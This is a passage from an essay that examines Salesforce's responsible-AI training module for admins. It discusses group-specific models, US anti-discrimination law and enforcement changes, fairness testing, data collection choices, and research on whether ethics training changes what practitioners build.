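where θ is between 0 and 1. At 0 the model ignores the other groups, and at 1 it counts everyone equally. The researchers tested this on dozens of datasets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no field in place of race or sex. It improved results on many and worsened them on far fewer. Without the borrowed data, separate models did markedly worse than a single model on a number of datasets.

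Even including group membership in a single model can make it less accurate for some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, added sex and age group to a model that screens for sleep apnea. Overall error fell from 20.4 to 19.4 percent, but it rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30. The researchers recommend training a second model without the group fields and comparing the two for every group, a simple check that the module could have included.

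The bigger difficulty is legal. One unit earlier, Salesforce warns that US federal law generally bars the use of race, sex and other protected characteristics in decisions about hiring, housing and lending. A company that uses an applicant's race to choose which model to apply is using race in its decision. Salesforce doesn't connect the two passages, although Dwork and colleagues warned that their own method is illegal in some places for tasks such as hiring.

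US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that treats groups differently based on a protected characteristic or a proxy for it. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it. For instance, a lender's model might use a customer's preferred language, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* lists as a possible proxy for race or national origin.

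As a rule of thumb, the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats it as a warning sign of disparate impact when one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. If 50 of 100 men get an interview and only 30 of 100 women do, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. A company can defend such a gap by showing a business need. But *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains that the company may still be liable if it refuses an alternative that would work as well and discriminate less.

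Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact rules. President Trump ordered them to deprioritize this enforcement in April 2025. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other agencies (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The same month, seven agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer special credit programs to underserved communities (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

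The CFPB has also removed or narrowed three protections in its fair-lending rules. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the changes on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Some states are moving the other way, including California, where the legislature has passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

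This retreat doesn't make separate models legally safer, because disparate treatment is still illegal. At the federal level, a lender now probably runs more risk by sorting applicants into models by race than by leaving a disparity alone. Disparate impact is also still part of employment law, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, and rejected applicants can sue without an agency's help.

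A safer approach is to use the same model for everyone but choose it more carefully. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that equally accurate models can select different people, and that some models select people from different groups at much more similar rates than other models do. A company can train many models and keep the least discriminatory one. *Statistical Guarantees* adds a rule for when to stop, which is that the company keeps training new models as long as the expected reduction in disparity is worth the cost.

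The module mentions none of this, although another Salesforce module, *Ethical Model Development with Einstein Discovery*, teaches how to detect disparate impact. Salesforce should have said that this module's advice on separate algorithms works best for groups that the law doesn't protect, such as small and large business customers.

### Trials, later checks and when to stop

Salesforce tells teams to run trials before release to make sure the system works across different communities. After release, they should regularly check the data it learns from and the recommendations it makes, because a model can pick up patterns nobody foresaw and a community's values can change. Salesforce also recommends paying people from affected communities to review the system and holding sessions with the staff who will run it.

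Under the unit's guidelines, people should also be able to correct their data or opt out. Correction helps someone whose record is wrong, but it doesn't let people change what a model infers from an accurate zip code. If many members of a small group opt out, the group becomes rarer in the data, which is the exclusion the unit is meant to prevent.

A more basic weakness is that Salesforce never says what counts as passing the trials. It gives no fairness measure and no threshold. A team could find that overall accuracy was high and truthfully report that it had tested the system. Salesforce has some excuse for not naming a number, since fairness measures conflict and a gap that is tolerable in marketing might be intolerable in lending. But it could have told teams to choose a measure, such as each group's false-negative rate, agree before the trial on the largest acceptable gap between groups,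 and delay the release if the result exceeds it.

The module also has no rule for when to abandon a project. Learners have to ask who is at greatest risk of harm and whose needs they have "assumed rather than consulted", but Salesforce then tells them to work toward solving the problems they find. It recommends community review mainly for correcting systems already in use.

The 2018 essay discussed whether to build a system at all, in the social systems analysis that the module dropped. Baxter suggested studying the affected community, or consulting an oversight committee or legal institution, before designing anything. She wrote that the Chicago police program made certain people targets for arrest without reducing crime, and she quoted a proposal by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo to weigh the police data against what residents said about policing in their neighborhoods. A learner who reached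 a similar conclusion about a planned model could raise it with a review board, if the company had one, but Salesforce doesn't say whether the board should be able to reject the model.

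## Why does Baxter want admins and developers trained, and does such training work?

Baxter's case for broad training starts with people who may have no AI team or review board. In Salesforce's 2019 announcement of the module, she wrote that any admin could now build a custom model "in a matter of clicks". Where a review board does exist, it can reject only the models that somebody brings to it.

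Admins and developers make choices that used to fall to specialists, such as which fields go into a model and how the company uses the model's predictions. In 2022, on Salesforce's podcast for admins, *Data Ethics and AI for Admins with Kathy Baxter and Rob Katz*, Baxter described a careless approach in which a company feeds decades of records into a model and tells it to find something. She said the model will find something, but it may be a coincidence or a biased pattern.

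Baxter's own team can't check all this work. On Salesforce's developer podcast, she explained that her team reads the product groups' plans for the next two or three releases and contacts the groups whose plans look risky. "We're not going to work with every single team," she said. The plans cover Salesforce's own products, not the models that customers later build with them.

She therefore compares ethics to security. Salesforce has a large security team, but every employee still has to protect passwords and avoid suspicious links. She likewise wants everyone to ask whether a product should exist and to know a few rules of thumb, such as being wary of models that use age, race, gender, religion or proxies for them. She doesn't expect anyone to become an ethicist. Baxter's *AI Ethics Maturity Model*, a guide for companies setting up an AI ethics practice, sets out who needs to know what.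 Everyone who works on AI should know the company's principles and its limits on how customers may use the AI. Perhaps only engineers and data scientists need to know how to measure bias. Teams can then handle low-risk questions themselves and call in the ethicists for the rest.

The comparison with security is imperfect because fairness is less clear-cut. Clicking on a phishing link is plainly a mistake, and a company can test whether its staff still do it. But Baxter told Maguire (2020), in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the field was still looking for a standard way to identify bias and an agreed safe level of it. A trained admin may therefore know that zip codes can introduce bias but not how to tell when it has been reduced enough.

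Baxter doesn't rely on training alone for ethics, just as companies don't for security. Einstein Discovery, which builds predictions from a company's data, warns users when they might be using a sensitive field such as age, race or gender, according to NVIDIA, which interviewed Baxter on its podcast. Admins can also choose fields to leave out. The warning reaches users as they decide whether to use a field, even if they have never heard of the module.

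### The birthday form

Rob Katz, a product management executive in the same office as Baxter, gave the admin podcast an example of how small these choices can be. A coffee shop wants to send customers a free drink on their birthday, so an admin builds a sign-up form. The shop needs only the month and day. If the admin also asks for the year, the shop learns each customer's age, and someone may later use it to choose the audience for an advertisement or to train a model. That can lead to unintended age discrimination. Katz's rule is to take what you need, not what you can. By the same rule, he said, a company should automatically delete a customer's gate code after a one-time dishwasher installation but may keep it for a landscaper who comes regularly.

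Baxter replied that leaving out the year makes it harder for a company to check whether its model treats older people unfairly, because the check requires knowing who is older. The model may still have picked up age from the year someone graduated or their years of experience in an industry. Some companies therefore collect the sensitive field on purpose, let only a fairness specialist see it, and use it only to check the model's predictions.

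Suppose a company uses a model to decide which customers get a discount, and the model relies on years of experience. An analyst needs the customers' ages, stored separately, to compare directly how often those under and over 50 get the offer.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, describes practitioners who mistakenly tried to remove bias by simply deleting sex from the data. An admin who follows a warning from Einstein Discovery and drops only the age field makes the same mistake, so someone has to explain what the warning doesn't cover.

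Katz and Baxter are both right, because the answer depends on what the company will do with the data. The coffee shop has no use for the year. A lender might have a very good use for it, although Deng and colleagues note that finance firms face limits on collecting and using demographic data. Baxter's arrangement also assumes that a company has a fairness specialist. In a small firm, the admin who builds the model may also control who sees the restricted field. Maguire asked Baxter whether companies would end up using such data for decisions once they had it, and access limits address that risk only as long as somebody maintains them.

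### The business case

On the podcast, Baxter offered a financial argument for admins whose bosses are unmoved by any of this. She cited a survey of 350 US and UK companies by the World Economic Forum and DataRobot, an AI software vendor. Thirty-six percent of the companies said they had suffered losses from AI bias. Of those, 62 percent had lost revenue, 61 percent had lost customers, 43 percent had lost employees, and 35 percent had paid legal fees.

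The second set of percentages is less alarming than it sounds because it covers only 36 percent of the 350 companies, or 126. Of those, 62 percent reported losing revenue, which is 78 companies, or about 22 percent of the full sample. The answers are also the impressions of executives and IT managers. A company can count its legal fees, but it would struggle to work out how many sales it had lost because of a biased model, and a company that never looked for bias would have nothing to report. DataRobot also sells to companies that worry about bias. Still, the survey shows that many executives believe bias has harmed their companies, which may be enough to get an admin a meeting.

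The argument can also backfire, because a company that cares about bias only for the sake of its reputation may do just enough to protect that reputation. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often use the argument to persuade their leaders, but that several studies warn against relying on it too heavily.

### Does training change what people build?

Few researchers have tested this directly. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

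The most relevant experiment is in Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *Biased Programmers?* (2020). About 400 engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's math scores from the sort of information found on a job application. Roughly four fifths were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each algorithm then predicted the scores of 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. According to an abstract of the paper, the biased training data contained people who fit common expectations about who is good at math. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

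| Training data | Help given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, but mostly not because of less bias |
| Biased | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting unrepresentative data | Less bias if engineers understood the advice, but most didn't follow it and did worse than with the reminder alone |

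The reminder made the results more consistent, but on average they were still about as far off. That is discouraging for the module, which consists largely of reminders and brief technical advice. The fourth group's result is more discouraging, since its members could program and had a grade or a fee at stake.

Still, the experiment supports one part of Baxter's argument. Biased data caused most of the bias, and admins often decide which data a model gets. About a third of the benefit of better data came from effort, because engineers with good data worked more hours and responded more to incentives. The experiment didn't test whether a course would lead anyone to find better data, because the researchers provided it.

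Cowgill and colleagues also tested an idea behind the module's advice on diverse teams. They found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But two men's errors tended to resemble each other, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. A mixed team may help because its members make different mistakes, even if none of them is less biased than the others.

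Stating principles seems to achieve even less than reminders. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 students and 105 professional developers. About half first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The others read only that their imaginary employer had strong ethical standards. Seeing the code made no significant difference to the answers on any dilemma.

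Knowing about a news story may have had more effect. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write software to evade a test. Of the other 44 students, 12 said they would, as did 42 of the 105 professionals, only one of whom mentioned Volkswagen. The researchers didn't control who knew the story, and students who follow that kind of news may have been more careful to begin with.

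In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" is short for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study of whether stories help practitioners spot possible harms. They asked 29 practitioners to look for harms in their own projects, first unaided and then with two AI-written stories about how a system like theirs could hurt someone. Some read ordinary stories, while others read vivid and surprising ones, in the style of a tale about maintenance software that neglects a building's accessible elevator because only one employee uses it.

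The average time spent on the task rose from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes with ordinary stories and from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes with vivid ones. People who read vivid stories found an average of 1.4 new kinds of harm, compared with 0.3 in the other group. More time and a longer list don't guarantee better judgment, and a researcher was watching, which may have affected the results. Only nine people answered a follow-up survey two months later. Six of them had read vivid stories, and all six reported concrete changes, such as stricter labeling of data.

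The module's stories about Kodak and the beauty contest are vivid too, but they are about other people's systems. One participant in the study, who worked on code generation, dismissed the well-known case of software that predicts reoffending as irrelevant to that work. After reading the tailored stories, the participant agreed that a coding tool could be biased toward English. Admins could get more out of the module by asking, for each story, how something similar might happen with their own lead scores.

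### What a short course can teach

Ordinary online lessons can teach people to spot a problem. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), scores for identifying the issue in one topic rose from 0.37 to 0.70 after static material and from 0.46 to 0.65 after an interactive simulation, though results varied by topic. It is less clear whether people can apply what they learn beyond the lessons. Trainees in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) did significantly better on the quizzes after each unit but not on broader tests of AI literacy. The first of its two groups had only 13 people, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement. Trailhead units also usually end with a quiz, so a badge is weak evidence of wider understanding.

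The largest gains from training appear in surveys. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), small groups discussed ethical issues in technology with AI agents, and their survey scores for ethical awareness rose by 1.43 standard deviations, a very large effect. The study compared scores before and after the discussions, and people who have just spent a session on ethics know which answers are expected. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) notes that most computing ethics courses rely on students' self-reports, and that few studies observe anyone applying the lessons. It also describes research where students' interest in ethics and confidence in handling it fell between semesters and recovered after another lesson. The effects of a single 45-minute course may fade in the same way.

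Training might even make people too confident in technology. In a survey reported in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), people with computing ethics training felt more able to make a difference, but they also had slightly more faith in technology as a fix for social problems. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the training increased their faith in technology.

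Employers often want short courses for reasons that have little to do with learning. *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and 24 people who had created training, at 16 organizations. Some educators preferred live sessions, where people can argue about a case, but felt pressure to offer self-study because it reaches more employees. One had to design an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour, about the length of the Trailhead module. Some judged their courses by testimonials. One recalled that employees knew their company had AI principles but couldn't name any.

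Longer courses may well be better, but the evidence for them is no stronger. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes eleven three-hour sessions with group exercises, for audiences ranging from engineers to policymakers, but includes no quantitative measure of learning. In *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) emphasize learning from colleagues during a project, which an admin who works alone can't do. None of these studies tested Salesforce's module.

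### Who answers for the result?

Training can also shift blame from Salesforce to its customers. If a customer's model harms someone, Salesforce can argue that it had warned the customer. In 2019, Verdict's analyst noticed the training's link to the acceptable use policy, which suggests that the training may have this effect.

Customers bear some responsibility, because they choose what a model is for. Baxter told Maguire that regulation should treat the creators of AI, the companies that implement it and its individual users differently. But Salesforce chooses the defaults. The host of the admin podcast remarked that Salesforce's date field includes the year, so an admin who wants to follow Katz's advice has to work around the product. Verdict's analyst pointed to IBM, which had released a free toolkit with 70 fairness metrics and 10 methods for reducing bias. The analyst called the toolkit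 an excellent start but not a remedy. By that standard, the warnings in Einstein Discovery answer the objection better than the module does.

A free course is also good publicity. Baxter's maturity model includes a chart of how Salesforce puts its principles into practice, which lists free AI education on Trailhead. So the company counts offering the courses as an achievement, regardless of what people learn. Deng and colleagues cite research on firms that adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations. One educator told Madaio and colleagues that corporate training teaches a "sanitized version of ethics".

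Baxter herself warns that a company that only copies generic principles onto its website is doing little more than "ethics washing". A course can serve as marketing and still teach people something, but Salesforce could answer skeptics better if it published what learners do differently afterward. In her model, Baxter already advises companies to track the effects of their AI on customers, and they could also track the effects of their training.

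### Can trained staff act on what they know?

Baxter has never argued that training is enough. She told Maguire that executives must first make ethics a priority and change what they reward. Training then keeps employees from being judged on goals they don't know how to meet. Her maturity model puts these steps in order:

1. **Ad hoc.** Someone starts asking whether the company should build a product, and informal support grows.
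2. **Organized and repeatable.** Executives back the work, a team forms and the company trains its staff.
3. **Managed and sustainable.** Reviews take place throughout development, and teams use tools and metrics to find bias.
4. **Optimized and innovative.** Poor results on ethics metrics can block a launch, and teams set aside time to fix problems left over from earlier releases.

Company-wide training belongs to the second stage of Baxter's model, along with executive support. An admin who takes the module at a company without that support is still in the first stage, as Baxter was in 2016. Her model also says that companies shouldn't judge their ethics staff by launches or revenue, or penalize them for trying to stop a launch, but ordinary admins don't have that protection. The model includes a minimum score for release, which the module lacks, though Baxter warns that people can manipulate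 metrics and that release shouldn't depend on any single one.

Research on workplaces supports her view. Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing and interviewing staff at a technology organization that had a governance team, templates and training modules. Most of the data scientists ignored these resources. One developer said she would use the risk assessment template only if she had to, and another team filled it in afterward to satisfy clients. More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that companies often put other AI work first, and start-ups found it especially hard to make room for ethics. In the interviews by Madaio and colleagues, practitioners wanted to learn how to raise a concern with a manager, and educators struggled to teach it. For an admin with little authority, learning this could be more useful than learning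 about another type of bias.

Deng and colleagues found that customer demand and regulation can both persuade executives to pay for this work. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing that duty and instead requiring the Commission and member states to encourage such training. An admin citing Article 4 in a request for training should check the current wording.
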